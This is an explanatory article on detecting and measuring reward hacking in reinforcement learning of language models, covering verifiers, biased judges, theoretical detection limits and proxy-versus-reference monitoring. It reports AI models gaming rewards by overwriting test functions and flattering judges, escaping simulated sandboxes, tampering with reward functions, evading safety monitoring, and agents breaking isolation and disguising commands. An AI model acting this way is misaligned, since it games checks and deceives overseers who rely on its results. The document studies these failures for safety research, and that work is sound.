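# Measuring Reward Hacking When It Cannot Be Observed Directly

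## What reward hacking is and why its extent is hidden

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, gets a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Reward hacking is a failure of this training in which the reward goes up although the model is not doing the task its developers intended, or is doing it worse than before. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models that write code, solve mathematical problems and answer medical questions, where reward hacking is usually harder to spot.

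### The training loop

Training starts with a prompt, such as a programming problem. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. It produces several responses to the prompt, called rollouts. In longer tasks, a rollout can be a whole sequence of actions. A verifier, which is any automatic check, then accepts or scores each rollout, and the result becomes the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable, and the process repeats with new prompts and a slightly different policy.

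Many current experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes a group of responses to one prompt and calculates each response's advantage, its reward minus the group's average reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives this formula both with and without division by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

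Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a hard problem, 15 of them fail, and one passes by a trick. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the group average is 1/16, so the trick gets an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. Training then strongly reinforces something the model did once. If instead four responses solve the problem, four use the trick and eight fail, the average is 0.5, and the real solutions and the tricks all get the same advantage of +0.5.

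### Where the reward comes from

The reward is only the number. Quite different things can produce it, and they go wrong in different ways.

For code, the verifier is often a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. For mathematics, it can compare the final answer with a known solution. The standard name for training on such checks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is the term used in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). A test suite is exact only for the inputs it covers, so a program can pass every test and still break on another input.

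Open-ended work has no such check. Developers often write a rubric instead, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care", and have an LLM judge (a second language model) score each response against it. Even with an excellent rubric, the reward can be poor because the judge's biases affect how it applies the criteria.

An older approach trains a reward model. People choose the better response from each pair, a network learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that such a network can learn to favour an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, because these correlated with human approval in its training data. They treat all of these reward sources as lossy compression, in which many different behaviours, including a valid proof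 and a fabricated one, get the same score. They also warn against the common assumption that programmatic checks are safe from hacking because they are objective.

Whatever its source, the number used in training is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is how well the response does the intended task.

### An obvious hack and a subtle one

*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, has an unusually clean example. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on LeetCode programming problems for 200 steps, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. A response could overwrite this function by defining its own run_tests(), though nobody had told the model so. Some of the model's replacements returned immediately without checking anything, while others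 printed the test values instead of comparing them, or checked a few cases with hard-coded answers.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. Afterwards, about 79% of its responses on the evaluation problems were hacks, meaning that the verifier accepted them although they failed the intended task. The researchers could count the hacks because they also ran the full LeetCode tests, which the model's code could not replace. A hack passed the model's own test function but failed the full tests. In another 14% of responses, the model overwrote the function and still solved the problem, so even this very visible trick does not prove that an answer is wrong.

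An LLM judge that favours self-praise might score a medical answer slightly higher if it commends its own thoroughness, even when the advice is the same. No function has been overwritten, and much of the advice may be sound. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation deliberately by adding a known bias to a judge, again with Qwen3-4B. Training with the ordinary judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, from 42.8 to 47.4. When the model was instead trained with the judge that favoured self-praise, its score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 while the reward it was trained on kept rising.

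With a pass-or-fail check, each accepted response is either a hack or it isn't, whereas a judge may give one response part of its score on merit and part for flattery. The amount of hacking is then the share of the score due to flattery.

### The definition, and the part of the score that nobody sees

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

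Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then beats one that cleans the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, but this is fragile. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, which would make it useless for training.

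In practice, then, nearly every proxy is hackable under this definition, which requires only that a bad move exist. Knowing that a proxy is hackable therefore tells a developer little about whether a given training run has made such a move. Researchers also use the term a little more loosely than the definition. Wang and colleagues, in their work on rubrics, count a run as hacked when the bias in its scores grows while true quality falls or stays the same, and most researchers would agree with them.

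None of this refers to motive. A model can exploit a loophole because training reinforced a habit, or because it is pursuing the score itself, which researchers call reward-seeking. A model can also behave as intended for an unintended reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

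For judges, the rubric study by Wang and colleagues writes the hidden part out as a sum:

judge score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything the judge rewards other than quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The noise is the variation from one scoring to the next. If the noise has a mean of zero, averaging over many responses shrinks it but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaged over a thousand responses, answers with a quality of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3 would still score 0.8, the same as answers with a quality of 0.8 and no bias.

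The average reward from a pass-or-fail check is a similar sum. Moya and colleagues assume a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, so the average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack. If a policy goes from 50% correct and no hacks to 40% correct and 35% hacks, its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75 even though it gives a fifth fewer correct answers.

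Developers see only the left-hand side of these sums because the verifier returns nothing else. The terms on the right are missing because developers have no cheap and exact measure of true quality. If they had one, they would have used it as the reward. They use tests and judges because the alternative is to have an expert read each answer. They also cannot subtract the judges' biases afterwards, because those biases are too entangled with each other and with real quality. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, even a complete record of prompts, responses and rewards is not enough to determine whether any hacks are present.

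Developers can read the responses, and anyone who knows what run_tests() is for will recognise the trick on sight. But they would be relying on knowledge of the task that the reward does not contain. There are also many responses to read. The small LeetCode run, with a batch size of 256 over 200 steps, produced at least 51,000, and someone checking them for overwritten functions could easily miss a different kind of flaw.

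### Four questions a measurement may answer

"Is this run being hacked?" bundles together several questions that call for different evidence.

The weakest question about reward hacking is whether it occurs at all. One confirmed hack proves that it does, but ruling it out is much harder. At the LeetCode model's starting rate of 0.09%, a developer who read 100 random responses would have had about a 91% chance of finding no hacks, yet those rare hacks were enough for training to build on.

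A hacking rate depends on which responses are in the denominator. *Steering RL Training* reports hacks as a share of all responses, about 79%. Moya and colleagues use the hacked share, which is the fraction of *accepted* responses that are hacks. For the same model, that would be between 79% and 85%, depending on how many of the remaining 7% of responses were plain correct answers. For a task scored by a judge, the natural measure is how much the proxy reward exceeds a more trustworthy score on average.

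A developer who wants to penalise hacks or remove them from the training data has to know which rollouts are hacks. An estimate that 30% of accepted answers are wrong does not show which ones are wrong. Moya and colleagues distinguish detection, where a monitor raises one alarm for the whole run, from identification, where it labels each accepted response. An identification method that makes many errors can still give a usable estimate of the total, provided someone has measured its error rates.

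Developers also need to know when hacking began, because that determines which saved copy of the model is still safe to go back to. Hacking usually develops gradually, so its starting point depends on the rule used to define it. *Steering RL Training* dates it to the step at which hacks outnumber correct responses, by which time a good deal of hacking has already shaped the model. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Staff restarted from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. With the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did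 not notice the tendency to hack until late in training.

### Two cases from 2026

A model that overwrites a test function is a nuisance and wastes computing time. The most direct evidence so far on whether undetected hacking does anything worse comes from an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, which the same Anthropic post summarises. The researchers deliberately trained a model of the company's large Opus class on 80 real training environments that a model had hacked in at least one earlier run or that reviewers had found to be hackable.

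They then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios where another language model simulated every tool. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated company and outside systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the same cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

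The comparison with the untrained copy makes this persuasive, since it points to the training rather than the scenarios. But the 80 environments were chosen because they were bad, so the model's exposure to them was more concentrated than in ordinary training. The tools were also simulated, and Anthropic was studying its own models. Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. It is unclear how common bad environments are in ordinary training, though during a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks and misconfigurations. Testing after training did not reveal the full extent of the problem either. In a later assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before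 release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

The other case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their written reasoning shows them trying to get past a check on how they had reached their answers,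 but as far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

This was an evaluation, so no reward was updating the models, and the investigation did not cover the incidents in earlier training. The report therefore cannot establish whether hacked rewards produced the behaviour, but it does show that agents directed a great deal of effort at the scorer. The finding about motive rests on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much for three people to read in six days on site, and METR says the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had also disguised some of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so part of the record was false, though only on a small scale.

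## What the reward curve can and cannot tell

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the reward curve plots the fraction of responses that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues write this acceptance rate as p and the share of accepted responses that are hacks as q. Correct responses then make up p(1 − q) of all the policy's responses and hacks make up pq, but the curve shows only p.

Suppose training raises p from 0.50 to 0.80, and q starts at 0.10. The run could end in very different places:

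| | Acceptance p | Hacked share q | Correct responses p(1 − q) | Hacks pq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| End, if q stays the same | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| End, if q rises | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If acceptance climbs along the same path in both runs, the reward curves are identical, even though one run has produced a much better model and the other a slightly worse one. Hacks became more common in both, so an increase in hacks doesn't by itself mean that training has failed. At 80% acceptance, the policy gives fewer correct answers than it did at the start only if the hacked share is above about 44%.

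### When reward rises and correctness falls

Over a small step of training, the rate of correct responses changes by

(1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

The first part is the gain from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards hacks. When acceptance is rising and the loss exceeds the gain, reward goes up while correctness goes down. At the start of the example, a rise of 0.01 in acceptance adds 0.009 to correctness, and q would have to rise by more than 0.018 to cancel that. By the end of the bad run, when hacks are common, the same rise adds only 0.005, and a rise in q of just over 0.006 cancels it.

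Moya and colleagues derive this condition for gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Average reward never falls under gradient flow, so whenever correctness falls, reward is rising, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

The condition doesn't explain why q would grow in the first place, since the verifier pays a hack and a correct answer exactly the same. Moya and colleagues trace the growth to two causes, which they call hack bias and correctness-to-hack leakage. Both concern the directions in which training can push the model's parameters. Let g be the direction that raises the (log) probability of correct responses fastest, and let h and n be the same for hacks and rejected responses. Under gradient flow, the hacked share grows exactly when

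(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The second term is hack bias. Because hacks earn reward, they shift the update in their own direction, and the shift is stronger when they make up a larger share of accepted responses. This term is never negative. It is also self-reinforcing, because a larger q increases it if the directions stay the same.

The first term is leakage, which measures whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Suppose correct programs use the example inputs in the prompt more than rejected programs do, and hacks use them most, by hard-coding the answers. An update that makes the model rely more on the examples then favours hacks most. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning to do the task properly works against hacking.

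Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which the policy picks one option from a fixed list for each prompt. Their settings gave an initial leakage of −1 and a hack bias of 4q, so the hacked share should grow from the start only if it is above 0.25. They ran it with starting shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Acceptance rose in all three runs. Correctness also rose at 0.1, but it rose and then fell at 0.3, and fell throughout at 0.5.

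They then kept the starting share at 0.3 and varied the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected responses. With a leakage of +1, correctness began to fall early, but with −3 it did not fall over the range they plotted. So even a developer who knew the exact hacked share could not forecast from it alone whether correctness would fall.

Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, showed the same pattern under ordinary GRPO updates. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but an error earlier, so copying the hint passed the check with a wrong answer. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers had first trained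 the model on examples of hint-copying, so the experiment shows training amplifying a hack the model had already learned, not discovering a new one.

### Why a fuller record does not help

A developer can record far more than the reward, including every prompt and response, the probability the policy gave to each response, the gradients and the parameters. Moya and colleagues call all of this the training record, and they prove that even a complete record is not enough to determine whether hacks are present. They also prove that the record does not guarantee a way to identify the hacks, or to remove them without losing correct answers.

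Suppose two developers train the same model on the same programming problems with the same tests, and differ only in which programs they count as correct. The first needs programs that work on ordinary inputs, and every program that passes the tests works on them. The second also needs programs to handle empty inputs, which the tests don't include. Some of the passing programs crash on empty inputs, so they are hacks in the second developer's run but not in the first's.

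If both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, they draw the same first prompt, produce the same response, receive the same reward and make the same update. The second step then starts from the same policy in both runs, and every later step matches in the same way. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore give both developers the same verdict, which is either a false alarm for the first or a missed hack for the second. If the monitor is randomized, its chance of catching the hacks in the second run equals its chance of raising a false alarm on the first.

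Telling the monitor that hacks exist does not enable it to find them. This part of the proof takes one labelling of the accepted responses as correct or hacked and swaps every label. Both labellings contain hacks and fit the record perfectly. Whatever the monitor concludes about a given response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them its chance of error is 50% or more, which is no better than random guessing.

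A developer might pursue the weaker goal of making hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer, which Moya and colleagues call selective control. This cannot be guaranteed either, because an adjustment that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct responses when the labels are swapped, and a developer cannot tell from the record which labelling is right.

This applies to the usual ways of restraining training. A common one penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. This limits how far the policy moves, but not whether it moves towards hacks or away from them. In the bandit, Moya and colleagues tested a different restraint, a penalty on steep reward gradients, under a labelling and its mirror image. Without the penalty, training was selective throughout under the first labelling and never under the second. With the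 strongest penalty, it was never selective under the first and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second.

Extra logging can't show which responses are correct, because gradients, probabilities and parameters all follow from the starting model, the prompts, the random choices and the rewards, and these are the same under both labellings. Asking the same verifier more questions doesn't help either. The responses may well look different from each other, but nothing in the record shows which kind is correct.

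*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes an earlier version of this argument. It describes a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot also earns reward for baking cakes, and from the rewards alone it cannot tell which of the two is false. The paper's proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption hides the reversal, so whatever the robot gains in one world it loses in the other.

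### How far the assumptions hold

These results depend largely on the assumption that any labelling of the accepted responses could be the true one. In the LeetCode experiment described earlier, the mirror labelling would count a program that empties the test function as correct and a program that solves the problem as a hack. No developer would accept that labelling. Moya and colleagues are clear that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can rule out the labellings their proofs depend on. They show that no method can work regardless of which accepted responses are actually correct.

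The result has a practical use, though Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem unsurprising because it allows any relation between observed and true reward. It means that any detector that works must rely on something beyond the training record, and the detector is only as good as that added information or assumption. The addition may be new information, such as an expert's verdict on some of the answers or the scores of a stronger panel of judges. Moya and colleagues, for example, use audits of accepted responses to build a correction to training. Or it may be an assumption about what correct work looks like, for instance that an honest solution never redefines the function that tests it.

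The observed reward can be far from the true one, because a corrupt state can give a high reward while being worth little or nothing. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the two are always close, but all their examples violated that assumption. They preferred to assume that designers have made certain states safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which is often untrue. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common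 causes of these errors.

The type of verifier matters because different types make different errors. On 500 mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted 52 false rejections and no false acceptances by a rule-based checker. This error pattern is almost the reverse of that of the checker in the proofs. An LLM verifier made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. Some rule-based checkers can still be hacked. Gupta and Joshi mention one that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

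These limits still hold when the verifier rejects some correct responses, because this possibility only adds to the labellings that fit the record. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q) plus the share that were correct but rejected, so the reward can be lower than the model's accuracy. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, there are no hacks, and the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers because of their format. The reward is then 0.48. If the model learns to use the expected format, the reward rises to 0.60 even though its mathematics is no better.

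Even a fixed verifier's error rate depends on what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. They caution that nobody has measured this drift directly during reinforcement learning with natural verifiers. Still, the result is a good reason not to measure the error rate once before training and subtract it from the reward throughout the run.

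Developers may also add tests to the verifier partway through training. Acceptance then drops with no change in the policy, which makes the curve harder to read. But if the new tests never reject correct work, any response that passed the old tests and fails the new ones was a hack, though responses that pass both may still be hacks.

The growth condition holds exactly only under idealised gradient flow, but the arguments for the limits on detection, identification and control apply to any procedure that learns from the verifier alone.

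### Clues in the shape of the curve

A developer who has only the training record can still look for signs that something is wrong, such as a sudden jump in reward or longer, less varied answers. These signs have some value, but each depends on an assumption about how training behaves without reward hacking, and all of them can appear when no hacking has occurred.

A sudden jump in reward can come from hacking. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, almost every rollout earned full reward, and real progress had stalled. In another run, the checker wrongly rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format. The model first dropped the format and then learned the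 task, ending at about the level of a model trained with a perfect checker. This late rise in reward came partly from the change of format and partly from real learning, with no hacking involved. A switch to easier prompts can also produce a jump.

A judge's scores can also jump without a matching improvement in the system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic search that revised a system's prompt and raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. From the score alone, this would have looked like a major improvement, although the search changed a prompt rather than a model's weights.

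A perfect training reward doesn't show that a model has improved either. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where a program can check exactly whether the cited reasons are the real ones. Four runs with different verifiers all finished with a training reward of 1.000. Their true scores were 0.865, 0.714, 0.692 and 0.667, against 0.731 before training, so one model clearly improved, one got slightly worse and two got clearly worse. Two further runs used a verifier with an outdated copy of the rules and finished with training rewards of only 0.619 and 0.458. Their true scores were 0.875 and 0.840, as good as those of models trained on the exact reward, but anyone choosing among the six models by training reward would have rejected both.

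When a judge favours length, longer answers can be a sign of reward hacking, but they can also come from a model that has learned to show its steps or check its work on hard problems. In the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, answers became shorter both in the runs with the exact reward (from 65 to 54 words in one of them) and in the runs where the model was hacking (from 65 to 57). The number of reasons cited did distinguish those runs. It fell in the exact-reward runs and rose in the hacked runs, because the model was padding its explanations with irrelevant reasons that the verifier did not penalise. That difference is a useful clue only to someone who already knows that padding is a fault in this task.

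A loss of variety in a model's outputs is just as ambiguous. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs became the bare phrase "Thought Process:", which fooled the LLM judge. That hack is easy to spot because the phrase answers nothing. Less extreme repetition is harder to interpret, because a model that has mastered a problem with one right answer will also give much the same response in all 16 attempts. The rewards within each group then become identical as well, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on real access-control policies, this happened in 85 of 150 steps even with the exact reward, because the task was already easy for the model.

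The overall shape of a run is no more reliable. Wahi points out that an imperfect proxy need not make true quality rise for a while and then fall as the reward keeps climbing. Many people expect this pattern, which would suggest stopping early. But a proxy that is always 0.2 too high still ranks every response correctly and does no harm. Other proxies can make quality fall from the beginning, so there is no good point to stop.

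A clue deserves less weight the more often it appears in honest runs. Suppose one run in five involves serious hacking, and a sudden jump in reward appears in 60% of those runs and 30% of the honest ones. Seeing a jump then raises the probability of serious hacking from 20% to 33%. That is a good reason to read some of the responses, but not to discard the training run. The 60% and 30% are invented, and researchers need runs in which they know the true score to measure the real rates.

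## Checking training rewards against a stronger reference

The training record cannot show which accepted responses are wrong, so a developer needs evidence from outside it. This is usually a reference score that is not used in training and might come from a stronger judge, a larger test suite or a human expert. Cost is the main reason not to train on the reference score directly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used a reference judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which made it affordable for periodic checks but not for every rollout.

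### Two curves from the same responses

The developer fixes a set of evaluation prompts before training starts. At each checkpoint, the current policy answers them, the proxy and the reference both score the answers, and their average scores form two curves. Both must score the same answers, because otherwise the curves could differ just because one scorer was given easier prompts.

Yang's group mainly tested a remedy that randomly leaves out rubric criteria during training, but their baseline run is a good example of the procedure. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the proxy) and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the reference) both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The two scores rose together at first. The reference score then peaked at 31.2%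 near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. In a second run on science questions, the reference score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

The proxy–reference gap is the average proxy reward minus the average reference score, on the same responses and the same scale. In the medical run, it widened from 29 to 44 points. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed since the starting model, to separate the judge's initial leniency from what the model learned to exploit during training. If the proxy and reference average 0.60 and 0.50 before training and 0.85 and 0.55 afterwards, the final gap is 0.30, but only 0.20 of it arose during training.

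The gap can widen without the model getting worse. In the medical run, the gap grew by 15 points, although the reference score ended only about 3 points below its peak. Most of the growth was extra reward with no matching improvement, rather than a fall in the reference score. A developer can only see this by plotting both scores, and Wahi likewise insists that the gap does not replace them.

Gaps on different scales cannot be compared. Rescaling the scores from 0–1 to 0–10 multiplies the gap by ten, and adding a constant to the proxy shifts the gap by that constant. Even two gaps in percentage points may mean different things if the rubrics differ. Late in training, Yang's medical run had a slightly larger average gap than the science run (40.3 points against 37.2), yet the science model had lost far more quality as measured by the reference.

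For this reason, Yang and colleagues interpret only the divergence of the curves, not the size of the gap. A judge that is always 20 points too strict creates a gap from the first step, but it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the reference's errors may change as the policy changes, which would weaken this argument. A reference judge that disliked bullet points, for example, would mark the model down further as it used more of them. They therefore also looked at which criteria the training judge over-credited and how the model's writing had changed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

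### The rise and fall of the reference score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, first measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. To make the scores comparable, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them.

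As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They plotted it against how far the policy had moved rather than against training steps. Their distance, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at about 1.8 when d is about 4.5, and returns to zero when d is about 12.

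Gao's team found a similar formula, R = d(α − βd), for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning that heavy optimisation against them hurt the gold score less. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model stopped it earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score.

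The formula has no explicit place for the amount of data behind the proxy, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), increasing it further cannot raise this limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. A value of K that was safe with one reward model may therefore be too large for another trained on less data.

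Extra data gives little protection because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data over exactly that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the form is uncertain there. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. The theory assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, and the experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested in real reinforcement learning.

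In both sets of experiments, a reward model served as the ground truth. This made the measurements practical, but they left out any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao's team also notes that reward models tend to be correlated, so a proxy may track an artificial gold score better than it would track human preferences.

### When the two scores have different units

Sometimes the proxy and the reference have no common scale. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. They logged a separate reference score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Subtracting this score from a weighted count of jargon would be meaningless, so they used two other statistics.

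The first is a rolling correlation between the proxy and the reference over a window of recent responses. A value near 1 means that better-paid responses are also better answers, and a value near 0 means that the reward has no linear relationship with correctness. It ended at −0.020. The other statistic, the regret gap, converts between the units:

regret gap = (rise in proxy since the start) − α × (rise in reference since the start)

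Here α is the amount of proxy reward that came with each unit of reference score during the first tenth of training. It is unrelated to Gao's α. If α is 2, and the proxy has since risen by 3 and the reference by 1, the regret gap is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. In the legal run, the regret gap ended at 1.097.

After training, the model's accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward favored longer responses, so they grew until they hit a limit of 256 tokens. Many were cut off before the answer line, which was supposed to come last.

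The regret gap is hard to trust here. It depends on the proxy and reference rising together during the warm-up, but this proxy ignored correctness from the start, so α may be little more than a slope fitted to noise. The reference score also fell by only about 0.07 when accuracy fell by about 43 points, because a model that guesses and a model that gives no answer both score close to zero. Before training, about 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% wrong, for an average of about +0.03. The percentage of correct answers would have been a much better reference.

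### Three judges and the exploitation rate

An average gap can hide what the model is currently learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much of the credit a policy has just gained is undeserved.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, chosen from different model families to reduce the effect of any one family's biases. The panel graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the grading.

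Every 25 training iterations, they compared the training judge's verdicts on 300 evaluation prompts with its verdicts at the previous checkpoint. A criterion is newly credited if the judge accepts it now but did not before. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the criteria with weights 3 and 1, and two of the three reject the one with weight 4. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. The criterion with weight 4 isn't included in the numerator because the panel did not reject it unanimously.

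| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that all three panel judges said the answer did not do. In medical runs with larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters), this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

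Results on HealthBench, which the team graded with yet another model, support the finding. The medical run with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The run with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

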